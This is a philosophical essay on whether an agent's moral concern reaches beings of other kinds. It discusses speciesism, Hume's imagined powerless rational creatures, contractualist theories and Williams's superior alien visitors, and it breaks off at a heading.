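# Moral Concern Across Species and Kinds: Whether an Agent's Values Extend to Beings Unlike Itself

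## What it means for concern to extend to another kind

Moral concern is the weight that an agent gives to another being's interests for that being's own sake. People give it readily to family and friends, less reliably to strangers, and to other animals in a pattern that is hard to explain with one rule. A family will sit up at night with a sick dog, pay a vet to operate on it and grieve when it dies. The same family eats pork from a pig that could also feel pain and was killed for food. People can do this without being cruel. The family extends moral concern to the dog but not to the pig, although neither is human.

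A kind is a species or any other natural or artificial class of beings, such as humans, pigs or AI systems. The general question is whether an agent that cares about its own kind will also care about other kinds, especially weaker ones, and what that concern depends on. Psychologists have tested versions of this question on children, adults and rats. Courts and legislatures face it when they decide which animals the law protects. People who expect AI to outgrow human abilities ask whether AI will care about humans, who would then be the weaker kind.

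### The predictive question and the normative question

Whether an agent will extend concern to other kinds is a predictive question, and whether it ought to is a normative one. People often confuse the two, partly because the same observation can prompt both. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* opens with the remark that most people think themselves entitled to kill, confine and experiment on animals in ways they would condemn if the victims were human. A survey could check whether most people think this, but it couldn't answer the question the essay then assigns to philosophers, which is what relevant difference justifies the treatment. Historically, people routinely denied moral standing to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the disabled, and predicting those denials correctly would not have justified them.

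The claim that moral concern should widen is also independent of the forecast that it will. In *Why I ... believe the tide is turning against speciesism*, the British psychologist Richard Ryder (2001) called speciesism, his own word for discrimination against animals because of their species, an irrational prejudice and said the tide had started to turn against it. He could have been right about the prejudice and wrong about the forecast. Speciesism could also decline for reasons unrelated to his argument, such as a cheap substitute for meat. Ryder (2023) later gave some evidence for the forecast in *Speciesism and Painism*, which counts twelve new animal protection laws in Britain between 1970 and 2010 and at least forty-two pieces of animal welfare legislation in the European Union. The count suggests some widening of the moral circle, the set of beings that a person or society treats as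 deserving moral concern, but it has no bearing on whether the older, narrower circle was unjust.

A dispute between two philosophers shows how easily an argument can confuse what people *should* conclude with what they *would* conclude. Travis Timmerman argued that people who call themselves speciesists do not really hold the view, because they would drop it once they saw what it implies. He imagines a baby called Anomaly, born to human parents with a mutation so large that she belongs to a new species on any genetic definition. She looks like every other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average dog. Anyone who ranks all humans above all nonhumans, and who defines species by genes, must rank Anomaly below other babies, which hardly anyone would accept. Timmerman has a companion case for definitions based on appearance. François Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist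 World, Really*, replies that this shows at most that such people *should* conclude that being human does not matter, whereas Timmerman needs to show that they *would*. Jaquet guesses that most would insist that Anomaly is human and reject the genetic definition. He is surely right that Timmerman's argument depends on a prediction, but he offers no survey of such people, so his own prediction is equally untested.

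The two questions would have the same answer for an agent that always found out what it ought to do and then did it. Whether any agent is like that is also a predictive question, and human history gives little reason to assume that people are.

### Status, sentience and speciesism

A being has moral status if its interests count morally in their own right or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* puts it, if it matters to some degree for its own sake. *Moral Status* breaks the idea into three parts: the being has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations rest on its interests. A painting has no moral status because it has no interests. Nothing can go well or badly for it, so a vandal who slashes it wrongs its owner or the public. Moral status belongs to the being that an agent affects, whereas moral concern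 is a fact about the agent. An agent may therefore care nothing for a being that has moral status, or care a great deal about a thing that has none.

The phrase "for its own sake" excludes much ordinary kindness. Immanuel Kant considered a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant thought the man breaks no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals grow hard towards other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* describes such duties as indirect, meaning that they concern the dog but are owed to mankind. Someone who lived by this rule might feed the old dog until it died and still show it no moral concern in the strict sense. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary philosopher in Kant's tradition, disagrees with him. She argues that to pity a suffering animal is to perceive a reason to change its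 condition, and that an animal can obligate a person just as another person can.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody can observe it directly, and the evidence leaves considerable doubt about animals as distant from humans as insects. Ryder prefers the word "painience", the capacity to suffer, because he takes "sentient" to cover only the senses. He imagines an alien that senses the world but reacts to damage only by reflex, without suffering. The definition of sentience given here also excludes that alien, so the two terms differ mostly in wording.

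"Speciesism" is used in two senses. Ryder, who coined the word in 1970, has always used it to mean a prejudice comparable to racism and sexism. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made it widely known in *Animal Liberation* (1975), likewise defined it as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species, and he argues against it on the principle that similar interests deserve similar weight. On this definition, people who think that humans rightly come first cannot call their position speciesism without conceding that it is a bias. 1000-Word Philosophy's introductory essay *Speciesism* (2014) therefore drops the reference to prejudice and leaves open whether speciesism could be justified. In this neutral sense, speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. The neutral sense suits the predictive question better, since an observer can establish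 that someone gives a pig's pain less weight because it is a pig's without first deciding whether that is unjust.

### Trait-based and kind-based views

On a trait-based view, a being's claim to concern rests on its own capacities, whatever its species. Philosophers disagree about which capacities matter. Kant chose rational autonomy, while Ryder chooses the capacity to suffer and accepts that a given amount of pain matters equally in a dog, a robot or a human.

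On a kind-based view, belonging to the same kind is itself a reason for concern. Some philosophers treat the human species as a community whose members have special duties to one another, much as parents do to their children. A Martian would not belong to that community, so it would lack this particular reason to spare a human infant.

Both views can lead people to put humans first, so their behaviour can look the same. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, Jaquet distinguishes direct defences of putting humans first, which appeal to species membership, from indirect ones, which appeal to a feature that is only correlated with it, such as the ability to reason. Someone who really cares about reasoning should extend concern to a nonhuman that reasons, while someone who cares about humanity as such need not.

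### Feeling, judgment and conduct

The claim that an agent's concern "extends" to another kind can be about feeling, judgment or conduct. It can mean that the agent is moved by the other's distress, that the agent says the other matters or would say so if asked, or that the agent gives something up for the other's sake. The household does all of these for its dog. It may well do some of these for the pig, since its members might wince at a lorry full of pigs on the motorway and agree over dinner that pigs should not suffer, but continue to eat pork.

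One reason for the gap is that something has to prompt a feeling. Korsgaard writes that nobody can hear an animal's cries as mere noise. That may be true, but only people close enough to hear the cries can respond to them. Stating a judgment takes little effort, so people's stated judgments cover more beings than their feelings do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people hold in principle that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have the same full moral status as any healthy adult, but they do not always hold this in practice. If judgment and conduct differ even within the human species, expressing concern for pigs is weak evidence that a person will do anything to help them.

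People can also favour one group over another before they form a judgment about moral status, or without ever forming one. Jaquet describes a white man named Buck who disrespects black people and treats white people better, yet has never given much thought to anyone's moral status. Buck is plainly a racist, but a questionnaire about moral status would not detect his racism. Jaquet thinks that many people favour humans over animals in the same unreflective way.

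When pressed to explain why they favor humans over animals, people usually point to humans' superior minds. The philosopher Stijn Bruers accepts this explanation and holds that people use species as a rough proxy for mental ability, as an airline uses a pilot's age as a proxy for eyesight. Jaquet suspects that people already have the preference and come up with the reason afterwards to justify it. To separate the two hypotheses, he imagines glasses that make any rational, self-aware being glow, and that indicate these traits more accurately than species does. If species were only a proxy, people would buy the glasses and begin to treat humans who don't glow as badly as they now treat animals. Jaquet cannot believe they would, and most readers will agree with him. But this is a thought experiment, and Jaquet himself raises a possible reply, that some mental shortcuts are less flexible than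 the ones he uses as illustrations. The case is still useful because it suggests a way to test the hypotheses, which is to give people better information about a trait and see whether they change their behavior to match.

Conduct is the hardest of the three to fake, but it needs careful interpretation. Someone who pulls a person from a fire and leaves a rabbit may still be giving the interests of both the weight they deserve, because the person may have more to lose. Jeff McMahan and Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human but not very bad for most animals. Good treatment is ambiguous too. A farmer may keep pigs healthy because healthy pigs sell. An agent that spares another only for fear of retaliation behaves like one that cares until the other can no longer retaliate, which is why the treatment of weak beings is such an informative test.

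### Six proposed conditions

Writers have proposed several things that concern might depend on. Some began as answers to the normative question. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, argues that a being can have rights only if it is capable of reciprocal accommodation with moral agents, so a rat that cannot reach such an accommodation with most humans has no right to be spared by them. Each proposal also has a predictive version, about when agents do care, which experiments or historical records can test.

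| Proposed condition | Predictive claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness in traits | Agents care about beings whose capacities resemble their own. | Steady concern for very different beings, or indifference to very similar ones |
| Shared kind | Agents care about members of their own kind because they are members. | Equal concern for outsiders whose traits and history with the agent match those of insiders |
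| Perceived mind | Agents care about beings that they take to think and feel, rightly or wrongly. | People who come to believe that an animal feels more than they had thought, and treat it no better |
| Familiarity | Agents care about the sorts of beings they have lived among. | Long daily contact without concern, or ready help for a type of being never met before |
| Power to reciprocate | Agents care about beings that can return help or answer harm. | Real sacrifice for beings that can do neither, with no onlookers to impress |
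| Low cost | Agents care where caring costs them little. | Concern that survives a steep rise in its price, or neglect where help is almost free |

A single counterexample does more damage to a strong claim than to a weak one. One well-documented rescue of a wholly unfamiliar creature would refute the claim that familiarity is necessary for concern. It would not refute the claim that familiarity makes concern more likely, which only a comparison across many cases could overturn. Most of the proposals are plausible as claims about likelihood but doubtful as claims about necessity.

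The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes everyday examples poor evidence. A family's dog is familiar, its moods are easy to read, it returns affection and barks at burglars, and the family gives up nothing by not eating it because nobody wants to. A pig is unfamiliar, can do nothing for the family and tastes good. Shared kind cannot explain why the family treats the two animals differently, since neither is human. Familiarity, perceived mind, reciprocity and the sacrifice involved all could, and this example gives no way to tell which of them does. Telling them apart would require changing the situation, for example by giving the family a pig to live with or making the dog very expensive to keep.

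## Hume's rational creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of creatures that live among people and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to resist them. However badly people provoked them, the creatures could never make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". The thought experiment separates familiarity and resemblance to humans from power, conditions that occur together in any real household. Hume concludes that the "laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever people wanted, and only human compassion and kindness would protect them.

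By "humanity" Hume means roughly what people now call humaneness. Zagorac (2015) explains in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that, for Hume, such creatures can be victims of inhumanity but not of injustice. Hume also does not separate the normative claim that people would not owe the creatures justice from the prediction that rules of justice would never arise between the two groups.

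### The circumstances of justice

Hume holds that justice is a virtue only because it is useful, and he argues for this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours. People already treat air this way. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, property would be pointless too, and Hume thinks marriage often comes close to this. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them without asking who owned it, and a decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can seize. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, with goods moderately scarce and people who favour themselves and their friends but can see the advantage of fair dealing. John Rawls later called such conditions the circumstances of justice.

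In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, part of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume described justice as an artifice that arises from the circumstances and needs of mankind. He listed moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions for justice, but not equality of power. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that he added equality of power in the *Enquiry*.

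Equality of power is an odd addition to the list. Rules of property would help nobody in a paradise or a famine, but they would help Hume's creatures a great deal, since people and creatures want the same scarce things and a rule could settle who gets them. The rules would not benefit the people, who can take everything anyway. Hume writes that "no inconvenience ever results" from using so secure a power, which is true only if one ignores the inconvenience to the creatures. He could answer that justice serves the interest of a society, and that masters and creatures are too unequal to form one. A defender of the creatures would reply that this is the point in dispute.

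The condition is more convincing as a prediction. The strong decide whether to adopt the rule, and self-interest gives them no reason to. Resentment may also matter for reasons other than the damage it leads to. Vaccari (2026), in *Resentment, injury, and the moralization of justice in Hume*, argues that resentment helps turn rules of justice into moral rules and then keeps people's moral attachment to them steady. If that is right, masters who never feel their creatures' resentment will find it hard even to see that they are doing wrong.

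### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume compares animals, colonised peoples and women to his imaginary creatures. He thinks humans plainly have this relation to animals, though he leaves others to decide how far animals can reason. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that they had the same relation to them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he says, men keep women in a similar slavery and let them own nothing. He thinks men are strong enough to maintain this tyranny as long as they act together, but that women can commonly use charm and persuasion to break up the male alliance and gain a share of the rights.

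Baier thinks Hume had women in mind in this passage. The *Treatise* has a chapter on the special duties of chastity and modesty that social convention imposes on women, which raises the question of whether women had any part in making those conventions. Baier also offers a milder reading. Children make no laws, yet the laws that adults agree on can give them rights. So perhaps Hume should claim only that the powerless cannot depend on the rules of the powerful to protect them, which is easier to defend than the claim that such rules would never protect them. The weaker claim still leaves the creatures without secure protection.

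*Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume* (Limongi, 2025) places Hume's imaginary creatures at zero on a scale of inclusion in justice, followed by animals, colonised peoples and, nearest to full inclusion, women. Limongi thinks that no creature living among people is wholly unable to make its resentment felt, because people catch the feelings of those around them. Women are best placed to use this, since they share marriage and conversation with the men who exclude them. Hume says that the boundaries of justice grow as people's views widen and their connections strengthen, from the family to a society of families and then to several societies that deal with one another.

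But Limongi's reading relies heavily on close contact. The women Hume describes as slaves were also wives, and marriage had not freed them. Hume's remark about the male alliance suggests instead that men's power over women depends on men staying united, and that some men can be won over. Limongi also retells a story from elsewhere in Hume about Scythian women who did not rely on men's sympathy. They found all the men of their city drunk, chained them up and put out their eyes.

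On the colonial example, Limongi stresses that Hume writes of what Europeans were tempted to *imagine*. She reads the sentence as a criticism of them, though she concedes that he asserts their superiority in his own voice. Native Americans could and did fight back. Strong agents act on the power they think others have, so a group may lose the protection of justice because its neighbours underestimate it.

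### A bargain with numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how a party's share can depend on its power. Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, both claim a harvest of 100 sacks of grain. If they cannot agree, they will fight, and a fight may destroy part of the grain. Suppose they settle by giving each the number of sacks he or she would have had after a fight, plus half of the grain saved by not fighting. The mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem gives the same result when both parties value every sack equally.

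| What Ben can do | Anna's sacks after a fight | Ben's sacks after a fight | Sacks destroyed | Anna's agreed share | Ben's agreed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight on equal terms | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Fight, but badly | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| Keep nothing, but burn some grain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If a fight would leave Anna with *a* sacks and Ben with *b*, Ben's agreed share is *b* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2. If Ben can only burn grain, he would come out of a fight with nothing, but he still gets 20 sacks because Anna would rather give up 20 than lose 40. If he can't even burn grain, Anna would lose nothing in a fight. An agreement would then save nothing, so a more generous rule for dividing the savings would not help him.

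Being useful gains Ben a share only if he can refuse to work. Suppose 30 of the 100 sacks depend on his work in the field. If he can refuse, Anna gets 70 sacks without him, so an agreement is worth 30 and his half is 15. If she can force him to work without any loss to herself, she gets all 100 and he again gets nothing. A farmer likewise takes wool from a sheep without having to bargain for it. Hume's creatures are also in this position, since he describes their relation to people as absolute command on one side and servile obedience on the other.

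A bargain of this kind also lasts only as long as the balance of power that produced it. If Anna agrees to an equal split and then buys a gun that leaves Ben helpless, she gains 50 sacks by breaking her word, unless somebody else will punish her for it.

### Two contracts without animals

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argues that rational people would accept moral constraints because each of them does better when all of them comply. He bases morality on mutual advantage, so rules of justice bind those who each gain from keeping them and could harm one another by breaking them. He would not accept every line of the table, because he thinks a fair bargain cannot start from what one side has gained by making the other worse off. Anna's plunder should therefore not count in her favour. But his reason is that people will not willingly keep a bargain that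 began in coercion, and Anna needs Ben's willing cooperation only if Ben has something to offer or withhold. Gauthier accepts the consequence that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality that rests on mutual benefit.

Peter Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, also denies animals any direct moral claim, but because they aren't rational agents rather than because they are weak. He starts from Rawls's theory, on which moral rules are those that rational agents would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own intelligence, strength, desires or social position. Carruthers argues that these agents, looking after themselves, would give rights only to rational agents. He assumes that no animal is one, but would grant full standing to any animal that turned out to be. On this theory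 Hume's creatures would have rights, because they can reason and nobody behind the veil knows how strong she will be, while a tiger would have none, even though it is strong enough to retaliate.

Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, objected that the choosers could just as well be ignorant of their species, in which case they would protect every species. Carruthers replies that humans constructed morality so that they could live and cooperate together. If the contract covered animals equally, he says, it could no longer explain where moral ideas come from or why people care about them. This is not a complete answer, since people can extend a practice beyond its original purpose. He has a better reply to those who would let some of the choosers speak for animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog whose owner has died. Someone could then be appointed to speak for mountains and old buildings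 too, and the only reason to stop at animals would be a prior belief that animals matter.

He also considers another American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory, in which real people who know their own situation look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Animal lovers might want to reject any rule that ignored animals. Carruthers thinks this would be unreasonable, because others who care just as much about dress, sex or worship could then veto everyone else's way of life.

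That leaves animals with indirect protection. A man may not kill his neighbour's dog for the same reason he may not burn his neighbour's car. He should not make a dog suffer where this would distress animal lovers, just as he should not deface an old building that the public enjoys. Carruthers admits that these reasons do not apply to factory farms, since people upset by the farms can avoid thinking about them. These reasons also do little to explain why it is wrong to torture a cat in private. Carruthers therefore adds that cruelty can be wrong because of what it reveals about a person's character, which brings him close to Kant's view of the man who shoots his old dog.

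The veil of ignorance is of limited use for predicting how a powerful agent will behave, because a real agent knows how powerful it is. It will follow rules chosen from behind the veil only if it already wants to treat others on terms they could freely accept. Carruthers supposes that humans have an innate desire of this sort, and that it evolved because it helped the species survive.

### People who cannot take part

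Basing justice on mutual advantage excludes some humans as well. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that theories of justice as cooperation between rough equals exclude people with physical and mental disabilities. She included Hume in this criticism, although he had no theory of a social contract. Limongi replies that Hume at least makes the exclusions visible, whereas contract theorists hide them behind an imaginary agreement. That is a fair defence of Hume's candour, but it does not protect disabled people whom the rules leave out.

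Zagorac reports two other readings of Hume that would keep humans inside justice. Simon Hope notes that Hume speaks of a different *species*, and takes him to rule out so great an imbalance between humans, who depend on one another. Jacqueline Taylor thinks that humans can make their resentment felt "except in extreme cases", which are the cases that worry Nussbaum. A woman with profound intellectual disabilities may be unable to protest in a way that a negligent carer would fear. Her relatives can protest for her, but their power protects her only while she has relatives who care. If they abandon her to an institution, she has no more bargaining power than Ben in the last line of the table.

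Carruthers uses other arguments to give such people full rights. He argues that rules withholding rights from them would be unstable, because most people care about their infants and aged relatives as deeply as about anything. He also argues that drawing a line between humans according to their reason would put society on a slippery slope. The stability argument again relies on the power of people who can make trouble, so it would also cover dogs in a society that loved them enough.

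No human can count on remaining the stronger party either. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Zagorac also cites, observed that a species with advanced technology could put all of humanity in the position of Hume's creatures.

### How far gentle usage goes

Hume thought that people were moved by sympathy as well as self-interest. Sympathy, in his account, is the process by which one person comes to feel what another feels. Someone who sees signs of pain forms an idea of the pain, and the idea becomes so vivid that it turns into a painful feeling of his own. This can happen even when the sufferer cannot retaliate or belongs to another species. People even feel for the long dead and for characters in plays, who can do nothing for them in return. Causey (2015), in *Fellow Creatures*, argues that Hume's sentiment of humanity could easily include other animals, and that his "general point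 of view", from which people judge without regard to their private interests, could then give animals something like justice.

Zagorac accepts that sympathy can reach the powerless but doubts that it protects them well enough. Humanity in Hume's sense, she writes, "feels extensive, but acts narrow". Hume says that the misery of any sensible creature affects people who see it up close, but he denies that there is any general love of mankind and expects people to do little for strangers. On this view, nobody is vicious for failing to help those outside their own circle. Kindness also leaves the strong in charge, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this complaint about life under even a kind master. The strong may then decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac borrows an example from Michael Ridge in which travellers with advanced technology find rational beings whose planet faces ecological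 disaster. The beings refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force, convinced that they are doing good.

Gentle usage is least secure when it requires the stronger party to give up the most. Zagorac reads Hume as saying that people owe those outside justice no protection for interests that conflict with their own. Even an agent who does care may stop helping when helping means giving up more, as the harvest example can show. Suppose that Ben is helpless but Anna now cares about him, and counts good to him a quarter as much as good to herself. He needs ten sacks to survive the winter, and each of those does him five units of good. With 100 sacks in the barn, one more sack does Anna only one unit of good. She gives him the ten, because each is worth 1.25 to her in his hands and 1 in her own. Any further sack would do him one unit of good, which she counts as 0.25, so she keeps the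 rest. In a bad year, when every sack does Anna five units of good as well, she gives him nothing, though she cares about him as much as before.

Sympathy of this strength would stop cruelty only when there was nothing to gain from it. Hume's remark about the colonists suggests the same, though it is one sentence and gives no details. Europeans had land and labour to gain in America and thought they had little to fear, so on his theory humanity was the only restraint left, and he says they threw it off.

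People can make kindness more reliable by turning it into law. Zagorac thinks Hume's theory allows for this, since the stronger group could come to see a public interest in protecting the weaker one and change its rules. Anna might then feed Ben in a bad year because she fears the magistrate. Her motive would be selfish, but since Ben could not have forced anyone to pass or enforce the law, other people would have to want it for some reason besides what he could do to them.

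Self-interest can also lead the strong to protect the weak if the weak have powerful friends or may become strong later, or if the strong hope that their own successors will treat them as they treated others. Each case depends on power that somebody has or expects to have. Without such power, actual or expected, reciprocity gives a self-interested agent no reason to hold back. Anyone who still protects creatures like Hume's must have another motive, such as sympathy, a sense of fairness or loyalty to a rule.

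## Williams's superior aliens and loyalty to one's own species

Brian Barry's technologically advanced species would put humans in the position of Hume's creatures simply by being more powerful. The English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined visitors from space who are also wiser and better than people. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture he gave shortly before his death in 2003, the visitors mean well, understand humanity, and conclude that the world would be better without it. Williams asks his audience whether they would side with the visitors or with humanity.

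Williams also describes a milder version in which nobody dies. The visitors would painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams, Grau (2016) takes this to be the difficult case. Most people would be glad to lose some of their prejudices, and they can't object that the process would be painful.

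On Earth, the most capable minds are human. In Williams's story, alien visitors surpass humans in every capacity that people cite to explain why humans come before pigs. Someone who ranks beings by those capacities must rank the visitors first, but someone who cares about humans because they are human need not.

### Why Williams thought the loyalty needs no defence

Williams held that ethics comes from human beings, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which human activities could matter or fail to matter. A person who puts humans first need only mean that they matter more *to us*, without believing that they have great cosmic importance.

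Critics ask for a reason to prefer human beings. One could cite language, culture or technology, but Williams asks why these should count for more than the astonishing things that insects do. One answer is that people value them, but people also value humanity, so the first preference is no better founded than the second. Another answer is that they are simply better, which Williams thinks assumes that the universe itself favors human talents.

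A set of teaching notes on the lecture, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, contains a good objection. Someone who denies that humans matter more also speaks from the human point of view, since there is no other. She can start from the thought that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, without appealing to a cosmic point of view. So Williams shows at most that his critics' values are no better grounded than his own. Grau accepts this and thinks it is enough to make critics less eager to reform everyone else's values.

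Preferring one's own species invites comparison with racism. Williams observed that racists and sexists mostly either discriminate without stating a reason or give a bad one, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. Supporters of human rights say openly that someone is a human being and treat that as reason enough. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also say "he's white" and stop there. Savulescu is right, but Williams had already granted that the difference does not prove the preference innocent. He thought it showed that the preference is so basic that any argument for it will appeal to values no more basic than the preference itself.

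Williams compares human resistance in the story to that of a people defending its culture against a stronger group that wants to dominate or absorb it. He knew that much lying and violence has gone with such loyalties, but he thought they could also give a life richness and character. The comparison best suits the milder version of the story, in which people stand to lose a way of life. It also suggests a limit to appeals to loyalty, since a people that keeps slaves can't defend slavery by saying it is their custom, and the visitors may see factory farming as a similar case.

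Williams did not want loyalty to excuse cruelty. He thought people already have reasons to extend their sympathies to other animals, and that doing so is itself a human disposition. He objected to the idea that the standard for those sympathies should be an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Such an observer, he said, would live in an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer and Savulescu replied that this applies only to an observer who counts suffering and ignores happiness. Grau answers on Williams's behalf that nobody sane could take on so much pain and find much consolation in the pleasures. That may be true of the observer's state of mind, but equal treatment does not require taking on anyone's pain, since a magistrate can give two victims' injuries the same weight without feeling either.

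The American philosopher Cora Diamond holds a related view, that "human being" is already a moral notion. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, quotes her at length to disagree with her. In her view, people learn what a human is partly by sitting at a table where they eat animals, rather than by first learning it as a biologist might and then wondering whether it matters. They hold a funeral for a newborn baby but not for a puppy, and they do not eat their dead. Diamond extends this sense of human fellowship to people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. She writes that someone who never gains the power of reason still has a human life to lead, and that the lack of reason is a terrible deprivation within that life.

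Her defenders separate this everyday notion from the biological species. Savulescu imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. He expects that nobody would mind much, and infers that species does not matter to us. Grau thinks people would go on regarding their silicon neighbours as human. The philosopher Kipke, according to a blog of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, likewise holds that nobody can see a human being without seeing a member of their own community. If her defenders are right, the limits of the human kind are less fixed than those of a biological species, and a visitor who shared human life for long enough might come to count as one of us.

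### Judging beings by their own traits

Singer's argument against speciesism begins with human equality. People differ in strength, intelligence and every other ability, so the belief that all humans are equal cannot be a claim about their abilities. Singer takes it to be a rule about how to treat others, namely that like interests deserve equal consideration. The rule is not limited to humans, so it also covers pigs. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, gives the example of a man who listens to Chopin and a pig who wallows in mud. If both benefit equally, their interests in these activities deserve the same weight, but this does not require treating the man and the pig the same way.

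The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, found a gap in this argument. Suppose that an innocent prisoner and a guilty one are equally miserable in jail. Many people think the innocent prisoner's misery matters more. If they are right, interests of the same size do not always deserve the same weight, and species could be another exception. Singer could say that "like" interests are those alike in every morally relevant way, but he would then be assuming that species is irrelevant, which is what he set out to prove. He instead defended the rule that interests of the same size deserve the same weight, and answered that punishing the guilty deters crime. As Jaquet points out, deterrence explains why societies punish but does not address the view that deserved misery matters less. Human equality also does not by itself imply equality for pigs, because equal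 consideration of *human* interests would explain human equality just as well.

Jaquet rejects speciesism for another reason. He argues that species is a merely biological property, like skin colour, sex and body shape, which imply nothing about a being's mind and don't justify giving anyone less consideration. This argument avoids the gap in Singer's, but it won't persuade Diamond, who denies that being human is merely biological.

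James Rachels, another American philosopher, called the trait-based view moral individualism. McMahan accepts a version that allows for special relations, such as the one between parent and child.

The view causes the most trouble when people apply it to other humans. Some humans permanently lack whatever capacity, such as reason or language, is cited to set humans above animals. If lacking it makes it permissible to kill a chimpanzee for some purpose, it should also be permissible to kill those humans for the same purpose. Defenders of animals usually start from the premise that killing those humans is wrong and conclude that killing the chimpanzee is wrong too. Rachels applied the argument to babies with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, who will never have a life story of their own. He thought it a mistake to show such a baby's life more respect than that of an intelligent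 and sensitive chimpanzee, though almost everyone disagrees with him.

Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon have tried to justify giving every human a higher moral status than any animal by appealing to what is normal for the kind. On their view, a human who cannot reason still has the status of a kind whose members normally can. McMahan replies with a case based on original sin, in which all humans are sinful by nature and deserve Hell, except for one woman whom God created without sin. It would be unjust for God to send her to Hell on the ground that sin is normal for her kind. McMahan suspects that people find the appeal to kinds attractive mainly because, in the cases they care about, it raises the status of certain humans.

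McMahan is just as critical of Diamond. He argues that funerals and burial customs can't settle who matters, because people have been wrong about them before. Many earlier societies thought the corpses of other tribes deserved no more respect than those of animals. He also asks what a severely disabled human has that his dog lacks. Diamond's answer is that the human has a human life to lead, in a sense of "human" that is not biological. McMahan replies that the dog can't reason either, and asks why its life isn't then also a human life with a terrible deprivation in it. Sharing in human life doesn't clearly separate humans from animals either. The philosopher George Pitcher wrote a memoir about two dogs that he and his partner loved as surrogate children, and McMahan thinks these dogs entered more deeply into human life than some humans ever could.

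Diamond would answer that McMahan keeps asking for a foundation that moral concern doesn't need. That may be a fair answer to another human, who learned the same customs at the dinner table, but Williams's aliens never learned those customs, so it may not be a fair answer to them.

Immanuel Kant gave unconditional worth to rational nature, the capacity to set ends and act on principles, in any species. Rational alien visitors would have to recognise this capacity in themselves. They and the humans they met would all be ends in themselves, so the visitors would be wrong to treat humans merely as means, however much cleverer they were. Kant left animals without this protection, and it is unclear how far his argument covers humans who will never reason.

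Christine Korsgaard tries to fill the gap. She agrees with Kant that only rational beings can make moral laws, but denies that the laws protect only those who make them. When a woman decides that her own comfort or freedom from pain is worth pursuing, she treats what is good for her as something others also have reason to respect. Much of it is good for her because she is an animal and has little to do with her reason. To be consistent, she must then respect the good of any creature for whom things can go well or badly. On this view, the visitors would owe humans something even if they thought little of human reasoning.

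### Singer's and McMahan's answers

When asked to choose between humanity and the visitors, Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it implausible that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but if that were so, he thought people should overcome the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu was less definite, saying that self-interest can justify fighting back, even when doing so violates a moral duty. Grau objects that this abandons Williams's moral question, and he prefers Singer's candour.

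Singer's followers could still resist the visitors in practice. Humans could not check the visitors' reasoning, and powerful groups have often told weaker ones that their disappearance would be for the best, so a sensible person would suspect a mistake or a lie. Williams's story excludes that possibility by making the visitors right. This is a fair way to test a principle, but it leaves out most of what people would have to rely on if they faced real visitors.

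McMahan wrote before Williams's lecture appeared in print and mentions it only in a footnote, as similar to one of Scanlon's arguments. Scanlon suggested that being "of human born" gives other humans a strong reason to grant someone human status. McMahan replies that parent and child have a close personal tie and that members of a culture share values. Belonging to the same species is not a close personal tie, and it does not bring shared values, since humans with the most severe disabilities cannot share a culture's values any more than animals can. He thinks it most resembles membership of a race, a purely biological relation that contemporary liberals regard as a bad basis for loyalty.

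Someone might still defend loyalty to the species as a useful habit that protects its most vulnerable members. McMahan doubts that it does more good than harm, because the animals it harms far outnumber the disabled humans it helps. Williams would not have accepted that test, since it counts everyone's interests impartially, but McMahan's objection is a serious problem for people who defend the habit by its results.

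### The symmetry test

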